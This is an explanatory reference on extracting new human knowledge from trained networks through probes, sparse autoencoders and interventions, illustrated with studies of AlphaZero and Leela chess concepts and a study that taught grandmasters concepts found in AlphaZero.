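# Extracting new human knowledge from the internals of trained scientific and game models

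## How knowledge is read out of a trained network, and what would confirm it

In knowledge extraction, researchers take a neural network that performs well on a scientific task or in a game and try to turn what it has learned into something people can use, such as a concept, an equation, a theorem or a hypothesis about a cell. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the function's outputs fit the data or, in a game, until the function wins. The people who train the network choose the data and the goal, but they usually do not know how the trained network reaches its answers, because training determines that.

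A network that outperforms every person at a task may hold knowledge that people could learn. The usual example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats transferring knowledge from such models to people as a distinct purpose of interpretability (the study of how networks arrive at their outputs), alongside trust and safety. *Explainable AI* (2026) makes an even more hopeful claim, that deep networks contain rich representations of physical phenomena, which may reveal new principles if researchers extract them properly. Most of the difficulty is in extracting them properly.

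A better score does not by itself show that a model contains knowledge people could learn from. A chess program may win because it examines more positions than a person can, and a medical classifier may succeed because of a quirk in how one hospital stores its images. People would not learn much from either. Even when a network has learned a real regularity, people cannot read it directly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contrasts networks with the traditional languages of science. An equation is explicit, so people can inspect it, pass it on and manipulate it by rules, whereas a network's knowledge is spread over many parameters, and a single parameter generally has no scientific meaning.

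### What people know and what machines know

Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, set out a framework that much of this work now uses. H is what people know about a domain, and M is what a machine has learned about it. The two sets overlap; in chess, for example, both include the value of a queen. Some knowledge is only in H (a player may know that tonight's opponent tires in long games), and some is only in M. Schut and colleagues search this last set, written M−H, for concepts, which they define as units of knowledge.

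People may be able to learn only part of M−H, perhaps a small part. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also treat a concept as a reusable unit of information, and they add that it need not have any natural human description. Nobody has a complete list of H, either. A strong player may have used an idea for years without naming it, so the claim that a concept is outside human knowledge needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence that the machine has it.

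### Activations, with a network small enough to check by hand

Nearly all of these methods use the network's activations, which are the numbers its inner layers compute for a given input. Researchers also call them internal representations.

Take a made-up network that scores a chess position from two inputs, the player's lead in pawns, $m$, and the number of open files near the player's king, $k$ (an open file is a column with no pawns on it, along which rooks can attack). The inner layer has three units. Each computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero:

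$$h_1=\max(0,\,m-0.5k),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,k-m),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,0.5m+0.5k)$$

The output is the score $s=h_1-0.6h_2+0.2h_3$. For a player two pawns ahead with three open files near the king, the activations are (0.5, 1, 2.5) and the score is 0.4.

Real networks differ mainly in size. At layer 19 of AlphaZero, one of the layers Schut and colleagues studied, a single chess position produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 unlabeled activations.

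### Reading the activations

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods for studying a network's inner computations into those that only observe and those that intervene. The observing methods require fewer resources, and most projects start with them.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a known property from the activations. No unit in the toy network counts open files, but a probe with weights (2, 2, 0) computes $2h_1+2h_2$, which equals $k$ whenever the first two units are both above zero. For the position above, it correctly gives 3. In general, the probe has the form $\hat y=g(Wh+b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $W$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $g$ turns the result into a number or a class.

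High probe accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to read off, but not that later layers use it. As Barez and colleagues note, activations can carry unused leftovers from earlier processing. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising. The standard check for this is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on those, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its high score is little evidence that the network encodes the property.

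A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. The probe's weights (2, 2, 0) already give such a direction, for "open files near the king". Schut and colleagues find theirs from examples. They collect positions where the concept is present, with activations $z^+$, and positions where it is absent, with activations $z^-$, and then solve

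$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z^-$$

for the pairs of examples. The constraint requires the positions that have the concept to score at least as high along $v$ as those that lack it. (Taken literally, $v=0$ satisfies this, so a solver also needs a margin or a fixed scale.) The term $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and keeping it small pushes most of the 16,384 entries to zero. The vector then has to separate positions that played no part in fitting it.

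Attribution gives each input or internal feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. In the toy network, the three units contribute +0.5, −0.6 and +0.5 to the score of 0.4. Attribution to the inputs usually uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. In this example, one more pawn raises the score by 1.7, and one more open file lowers it by 1.0. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends this to mathematicians and physicists as a way to rank the quantities a network relies on. Attribution is a useful first look, but it is fallible. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that the results of some methods change little when the model's parameters change, although an explanation of the model should depend on those parameters.

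Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs, without fixing the formula's form in advance. When run on the toy network for positions where all three units are above zero, it should return $s=1.7m-k$, with no trace of the inner layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels, so they can only find what somebody thought to look for. Inspecting single units does not solve this problem, because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction that spans many units.

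A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It has an encoder $E$, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z=E(h)$, and a decoder $D$, which rebuilds the activations from that list. Each position in the list corresponds to one entry in a learned dictionary of directions. That entry is what the word "feature" means in the rest of this reference, at least where SAEs are concerned. Training minimises, on average over many inputs,

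$$\|h-D(z)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each active feature so that the autoencoder describes each input with only a few, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. With a dictionary eight times as long as the activation vector, 1,000 activations would give 8,000 features, of which perhaps 50 are active on any one input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for $k$.

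Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find. This makes it attractive for discovery, but it also means the features have to be named afterwards. A person or a language model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and proposes what they have in common.

The dictionary is also less reliable than it looks. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. The frequent, clear features tend to recur, while the rare ones vary. A feature may also fail to activate where it should because a more specific feature has taken over its role. For example, a "starts with S" feature may not activate on "short" if that word has its own feature. The survey recommends treating an SAE's features as one workable decomposition among several. This seems right, and it is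 a reason to be careful about claiming that a network "contains" a given feature.

### Changing the activations

An intervention on the model removes, amplifies or replaces something inside it to see whether the output changes. Setting the toy network's second unit to zero raises the score from 0.4 to 1.0, so the score depends on that unit. One can also remove a direction and leave the units in place. Subtracting from (0.5, 1, 2.5) the part that lies along the probe's direction (2, 2, 0) gives (−0.25, 0.25, 2.5). The probe's reading falls from 3 to 0, and the score falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Unlike the probe's reading alone, this drop in the score is evidence that the toy network's output depends on the information the probe found.

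Schut and colleagues need a step of this kind for the same reason. If a vector separates positions on a held-out test, the concept can be read from the activations. To find out whether the network also uses the concept, they amplify it inside the network. In the replacing version, called patching, researchers copy activations from one input into the computation on another and check whether the output changes to match the first input.

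According to Barez and colleagues, a good intervention result should show that removing a feature removes the associated behaviour, activating it alone produces that behaviour, and other behaviours stay mostly the same. A null result is harder to interpret, because a network can store the same information in several places and keep working when it loses one of them.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compared an enrichment test of SAE features with experiments that removed features from the model. The enrichment test checks whether the inputs that activate a feature carry a given label more often than chance would produce. It rejected every dummy feature, but when the features it accepted were removed, only some of the removals had effects specific to the labeled concept. A label can therefore correctly describe when a feature is active without describing what the feature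 does in the model.

### Rediscovery and new claims

Before looking for unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues tested their method on concepts that chess players already have. Recovering something known from a model, called rediscovery, is a sensible way to test an extraction method because there is an answer to compare with. If a method cannot find a familiar concept in a network that plays superbly, either the method is weak or the network does not use the concept.

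A method's success at rediscovering known concepts is only partial evidence that its new claims are right, and there are no known answers to check those claims against. Known concepts are probably easier to find because they tend to be common and clear-cut, which is why people have names for them. Common, clear features are also the ones that recur from one SAE to the next. A concept that people have missed may well be among the rare features, where the method is least stable. An open-ended search also creates more chances for false positives than a search for a known concept, which can stop once the concept is found. If a test wrongly passes one in 1,000 features, a search through 10,000 for anything that looks meaningful should produce about ten false positives.

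So a new claim needs evidence of its own, and most writers on the subject now agree that it is only a hypothesis until that evidence arrives. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* describes "conjecture generation", in which the trained network supplies candidate patterns that a scientist then has to state precisely and prove. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly treats mechanisms found inside models as candidate hypotheses, with predictions that researchers should test independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model itself. *Position* (2026) goes further, proposing that researchers present a claim about a mechanism as "bounded evidence" and state what it leaves open if it has not faced tests such as interventions or checks that the mechanism stays the same across different settings.

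### Five levels of confirmation

"Independent evidence" can mean anything from a held-out part of the same dataset to a replication on another continent. The list below sorts it into five levels, and every case in the sections that follow is assigned one. The ordering is specific to this reference and is not a standard of the field.

1. The account is faithful to the model: the network really does compute its output in the way the account describes.
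2. It holds on data held back from training.
3. It holds on data that somebody collected independently, with other instruments, say, or from other patients.
4. It survives an experiment or a proof.
5. Other groups reproduce it or use it.

The toy network shows how little we learn at the bottom level. The formula $s=1.7m-k$ is perfectly faithful to that network wherever all three units are above zero, but we learn nothing about chess from it because the weights are invented. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes interpretability as being about the model and not the world. Much of the field's quality control stays at this level. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging an interpretability result: whether attributions match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the account covers, how stable it is, whether the parts it names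 are causally responsible, and whether people can understand it. These are good criteria, but a result could meet all of them without anyone learning anything about proteins or planets.

Testing on held-out data rules out memorisation but not a quirk of the dataset, since the held-out part usually comes from the same laboratory and instruments and has the same labelling mistakes. Independently collected data can expose such a quirk, but a correlation that appears in every dataset may still not be causal. An experiment that changes the supposed cause can show whether it is.

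A claim does not have to pass every level in order. A theorem needs no fresh data, because its proof covers every case. A claim can even skip the bottom level, since a mathematician could misread a network, guess a formula from the misreading, and then prove it. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) objects more generally to ranking types of evidence. It argues that proof, held-out computation, controlled intervention and replication support different kinds of claim, and that none is the strongest for every kind. It adds that independence is a matter of degree. Two simulations can share assumptions about the mechanism, and a second laboratory can repeat the first one's protocol and analysis, including any errors. Use by others is even weaker evidence of truth, since people can build on a result for years before anyone checks it.

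## Human chess concepts found inside chess engines

Chess is well suited to studying whether networks rediscover human concepts, because chess engine programmers have already written many of these concepts as exact functions. Researchers can compute a concept's value for any position and then check whether a trained network represents that value.

### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For a position $z_0$, the network computes

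$$(p,v)=f_\theta(z_0)$$

Here $p$ gives each possible next move a probability, and $v$ is the expected result of the game, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, tries out continuations from the current position, using $p$ to choose which moves to explore and $v$ to judge the positions they lead to. In training games it runs 800 of these trials per move and favours the moves it explored most.

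The network starts with random parameters, and AlphaZero plays against itself. Training pulls $p$ toward the search's distribution over moves and $v$ toward the result of the game. The search looks further ahead than the network alone, so its choices are somewhat better, and training the network to imitate them improves later searches. Training uses no human games, so if the network holds human concepts, it did not get them by copying people.

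### Probes for Stockfish's concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network alone, without its search. They took concepts from Stockfish 8, an engine whose programmers hand-wrote rules for scoring material, mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

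For each concept, they computed its value in positions from human games and trained a sparse linear probe to predict that value from the activations. They did this separately for each of the 20 layers, and for copies of the network saved at different points over a million training steps. The result is a chart for each concept of where in the network, and when in training, a probe can read it. For numerical concepts the score is

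$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's true value in held-out position $m$, $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, and probes for random targets scored zero everywhere. The high scores therefore reflect something that training added.

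Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of which side is ahead, is a demanding test. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer preprint of the study, reports that $r^2$ for this score was very low early in training. It began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 after ten layers by step 64,000, and levelled off at about step 128,000.

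In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position above Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because separate code extends the search until the exchange is over. AlphaZero has no such code, so its network has to account for the capture. These errors therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the two engines. The team found them in the first combination of concept, layer and saved copy it examined.

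A second concept, imbalance, went differently. This is Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, such as the pair of bishops. Probes could read it from the early layers, but after about 100,000 steps it became harder to read from the later ones, and they could not recover it from the last layer before the outputs. To see which concepts go along with AlphaZero's own judgement, McGrath and colleagues fitted

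$$\hat v=\tanh(w\cdot c+b)$$

where $c$ lists the values of six Stockfish concepts and the weights $w$ show how much each helps to predict $v$. Imbalance received a small weight at around 32,000 steps, which soon fell back to almost zero. Someone who had probed only an early layer might have concluded that AlphaZero judges positions partly by imbalance, and would probably have been wrong.

A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have found something that only accompanies the concept in ordinary games. Interventions can help, but McGrath and colleagues point out that chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

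When researchers rediscover a human chess concept in a network, such as the value of a queen, they only need evidence that the network holds the concept, because players already know the chess. McGrath and colleagues' probes reach level 2 because they work on held-out positions and a second training run produced similar charts. But without interventions, they do not establish level 1, a faithful account of how the network computes its output.

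### A burst of learning, and Kramnik's reading of it

AlphaZero learned much of its basic chess knowledge in a short stretch of training. It learned the value of material mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and standard openings between steps 25,000 and 60,000. For instance, the four most common replies to White's king's-pawn opening together had 20% of the probability at first, the share expected if all twenty legal moves were equally likely, and rose to 80% over the latter period.

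Before seeing the probe results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, read games between copies of AlphaZero saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. He thought the 16,000-step copy valued material crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the 32,000-step copy valued material soundly. In his judgment, the 64,000-step copy handled king safety better, and the 128,000-step copy was better at identifying which attacks would succeed. The fitted weights show a similar order, since material was significant by step 2,000 and king safety grew substantially only from about step 32,000. One expert's impressions are modest evidence, but these came from the games and not from the activations, so their agreement with the weights lends the findings some support.

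Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. The team tested this by having the copies play from ten tactical and ten positional openings. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, they gained 365 Elo rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, they gained 152 and 123. Both differences fit his view, but they are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial.

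Anyone hoping to learn chess from a single AlphaZero network could easily mistake its preferred opening move for the best one. Four training runs with different random starting points produced networks that favoured two different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. Two networks gave about 90% of the probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move that players consider about equally good.

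### Are the deeper layers alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a different engine, a 270-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind language models) that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested three kinds of probe for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but was typically between 50% and 65% by layer 15, compared with 50% for random guessing.

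They also built a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. When they trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on these positions, accuracy fell further. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy dropped from 83.6% to 72.4%. The paper's abstract puts the drop at 10–20%, but in its results the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the 18 combinations of concept and probe, and averages about 7.6.

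Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers drift toward "alien" representations. The Chess960 result gives some support to the first claim, since a general concept should still be detectable when the back row is shuffled. However, the probes had also been trained only on ordinary chess, so they may account for some of the failure. Training them on Chess960 did not settle the question, because there were only 40 positions per concept. The most flexible of the three probes, which reads a whole layer at once, scored lowest throughout and may well have had too little data.

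The claim about alien concepts is weaker. A probe for knight outposts can fail at layer 15 because the network has replaced the concept with one no player has thought of, because the concept is still there in a form the probe cannot read, or because the network has already used the information and dropped it. McGrath and colleagues offered the last two explanations for the concepts that faded in AlphaZero. The final layers have to produce a move and may have little need for a description of the position.

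Some human concepts become harder to detect in AlphaZero's later layers, but probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move became more accurate throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using human labels. One pattern in layer 18 appeared to mark good squares to move to, an idea familiar to human players, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

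The deep layers could therefore contain unfamiliar concepts, but a failed probe for a familiar concept does not show that they do. Someone has to find an unfamiliar concept and show that it works, as Schut and colleagues tried to do. The early-layer concepts in this transformer reach confirmation level 2 but only partly reach level 3, because accuracy falls on the separately collected Chess960 positions. The claim about alien concepts does not yet reach any level.

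### The dispute over look-ahead in Leela

Human players also calculate, working out in their heads what will happen after each move. Researchers studying Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, disagree about whether a network can learn to do something similar without a search program. The network they study is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they can examine what it stores on a particular square.

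Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected puzzles with a single winning move. They kept the 22,500 out of 900,000 that Leela's network solved but a weaker network could not. In one, White gives up a knight on square g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook will not reach h4 until White's next turn.

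To test this, they altered each position slightly so that a different move became best, then patched activations from the altered board into the original computation, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55.

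One attention head also carries this information back to the first move. In a transformer, an attention head passes information between positions, here the squares of the board, with a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs. Setting the single weight from the follow-up square to the first move's square to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. A simple probe predicted the follow-up square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

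*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Leela could have produced all this by memorising patterns that span several moves, since such a pattern would also have to involve the square where the rook will land. The post tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, which are unlike ordinary games and have only one winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly over half. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, though they should have been harder if it was calculating its way to checkmate. Calculation should also have made its estimated chance of winning high when it found the move, but the estimate was around 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% for those it missed.

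Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that Leela often finds the first move because it looks natural, without finding the mate. His team had used a weaker network to filter out easy puzzles and avoid this. He also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and p.b. accepted that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would fit the results. Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. The interventions show that activations tied to a future move affect the present choice, at least in hard puzzles, but not whether the network finds that future move by a general procedure or from a very large stock of patterns. Jenner and colleagues did not claim to have found a search that compares different lines of play.

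Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence of such a comparison. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. He also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves, although the probe's accuracy at that depth was low. But the effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle, perhaps more than they would if the network used a general procedure. The attention head from the earlier study mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the follow-up move landed on a different square. In some types of puzzle, no single head mattered much.

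The network can also represent the winning line and still play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles they call "forgotten", an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output did not. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The signs of look-ahead remained. A probe could predict the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention weight still reduced the probability of the correct move.

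Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which usually helps but overrides the solution in these positions. They used another Stockfish 8 concept to push the activations at layer 13 toward giving less weight to the opponent's threats, and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before, so some of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive overall, which tends to help on puzzles. Random pushes helped much less. The training goal does not seem to cause the forgetting, because the search that produces Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its trials on the correct move.

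This is a reason for anyone trying to extract knowledge to look inside a network even where its play is wrong. It also means finding a calculation inside a network does not tell us what the network will play. The basic look-ahead result has the strongest support of the rediscoveries in this section. Interventions put it at level 1, and two later groups reproduced parts of it, which is level 5. These replications are not fully independent, because both groups studied the same network and Sandmann and colleagues built on the original code.

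## Teaching grandmasters concepts found in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't have, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. The work appeared as a preprint in 2023, and PNAS published a revised version in 2025. It is unusual because it both extracts concepts from a network's activations and tests them on people.

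### From a search tree to a vector

To collect hard positions, Schut and colleagues first had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. They kept 3,974 positions in which the fully trained program and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. The stronger version's choices in these positions reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training, when it already played extremely well.

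The researchers ran AlphaZero's search on each position and compared the line it chose with worse lines from the same search tree. A line counted as worse if AlphaZero rated it at least 0.2 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, or if the search visited it clearly less often. This left out cases where AlphaZero picked one of two equally good lines more or less by chance.

The network turns every position along these lines into activations. Write $z_t^+$ for the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ for those at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move $j$. The concept vector $v$ solves

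$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_{t,j}^-\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le \tilde T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line (5 or 10 moves, counting both sides') and $\tilde T$ is the last move at which a worse line may branch off. As with known concepts, the objective keeps $v$ sparse, but the constraint now compares lines of play: the chosen line has to score at least as high along $v$ as the worse ones at every step. The idea is that AlphaZero chose its line because the line increases something, such as the activity of its pieces, and $v$ is a candidate for that something. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. The constraint covers a whole line because a chess plan takes several moves to carry out.

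Finding a vector this way is weak evidence of a new, general concept, because a single starting position yields a few dozen inequalities at most, and a vector with 16,384 entries can almost always satisfy that many. Schut and colleagues expect many of the vectors to describe known concepts or to fit only the position they came from. The method therefore relies mostly on later filters to remove those vectors.

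Schut and colleagues checked the optimisation on concepts with known labels. At layer 19, the constraints held on 99% of unseen examples for the presence of a piece and on 92% for the themes of the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles sorted by strategic idea. For Stockfish's concepts, they held on 76%, where guessing would give about 50%. Amplifying the Strategic Test Suite vectors inside the network also helped it solve more puzzles on those themes, which is evidence that the network uses those directions. The reported amplification test covers only these themes, not the new concepts.

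### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

Schut and colleagues required a concept to be teachable, so they tried to teach each candidate to another network. They first collected the candidate's prototypes, positions where, at every step, AlphaZero's chosen line again scores higher along $v$ than a worse line. The student was the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

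Students learned the remaining concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student agreed with AlphaZero on unseen prototypes as often as a copy that had trained by self-play for between 10,000 and 250,000 steps. As a control, Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less on the concept's positions. The prototypes therefore have something in common that random positions lack. However, the students trained on a concept also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions. Part of what they learned from the prototypes was apparently general chess skill, and the same may be true of the grandmasters.

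The remaining filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and put the activations for each set in a table with one row per position. A table's rank is the number of independent directions its rows span. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, out of a possible 16,384. At layer 23, in the part of the network that chooses moves, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. The raw board descriptions had almost the same rank (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games), so the difference does not seem to come from more varied boards in AlphaZero's games.

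Schut and colleagues use the rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and they take the gap as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. A gap of about 5% is weak evidence for this. The same network produced both tables, and it learned from its own games, so it may just make finer distinctions among positions like those it trained on.

They then scored each concept vector by how well they could rebuild it from each set of games:

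$$\text{novelty}(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

Here $u_i^h$ and $u_i^a$ are the main directions in the activations for the human games and for AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is the number of directions used. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions rebuild the vector more accurately than the human ones do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Multiplying the two survival rates shows that about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

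This filter probably favours acceptance because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, but more than a quarter of the remaining concepts still failed to get a positive score. A positive score shows that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, as this one network represents both. A grandmaster could still know the idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

### The lessons

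The preprint names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had co-authored the earlier study of human concepts in AlphaZero, and Gukesh has since won the world title.

In the first phase, each player had two hours at home to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts, and to write down their thoughts. In the second, they spent an hour with the same puzzles, AlphaZero's preferred continuation for each, and the main alternatives. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random between the first and third phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it.

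In one typical puzzle, White's queen and rooks are attacking Black's king, which has lost some of its protection. The grandmaster who got this puzzle continued the attack by capturing with a rook on that side of the board, as most strong players would. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to White's first row so that it can cross to the other side, where the rest of White's pieces will follow. White cannot break through near the king, and according to Schut and colleagues, the retreat starts the only plan that keeps an advantage. It looks wrong to a person because it relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise.

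### The scores

All four players scored higher after the lesson than before it. The counts below come from the PNAS article, with totals in the bottom row.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

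The fourth player's second score is uncertain. The preprint gives it as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles, and the improvement of 6 percentage points in the PNAS article also fits 16 puzzles better than 15. With 16, the total after the lesson would be 24 of 52. The difference hardly matters, but the numbers are small, and Player 1 alone accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Only one player studied each concept, so each result depends on one person and about eight puzzles. If the players had learned nothing and had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle (their average over both tests), luck alone would have raised the score on four or five concepts and lowered it on about as many. The actual results are better than that, but not by a wide margin.

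Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative, cannot give a standard error below about 0.32. The gain would still pass the usual significance test with a standard error of 0.32, but not with one of 0.39 or more. The true figure can't be calculated because the article does not give the score for every concept. The study is better described as a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues call it elsewhere in the article, where they also say that statistical conclusions will need a larger study.

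### A concept learned and a concept missed

On one concept, a grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four. In a puzzle from the first test, AlphaZero puts a bishop on a square where Black can chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour makes Black move one of the pawns in front of the king, which leaves the king weaker. In one line, White gives up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a terrible trade. White is better in this line because Black's pawn has moved, and would be losing if it were still on its old square.

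In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn from in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. To describe the concept, they built a graph that links new concept vectors to known ones, and found links to "space" (control of territory) and "recapture". But they also report that the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so these two don't narrow down the concept's meaning much. Nobody has yet managed to write down what the concept is, even if the grandmaster did learn it.

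Schut and colleagues illustrate unsuccessful learning with a concept that involves playing for space while behind in material. In the first test, White is a pawn down and advances the pawns on the king's side. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move, but not all of the plan behind it. In the later test, White is again behind in material, and AlphaZero pushes a pawn up the far edge of the board to damage Black's pawn structure, without hurrying to win the material back. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could use a rook to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero calculates further and evaluates the rook as badly placed.

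So this player saw the move and disagreed with it. Schut and colleagues noticed that players in the later test also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. The scores may therefore understate what the players learned. They may also reflect players learning to recognise the sort of move AlphaZero makes without understanding why it works.

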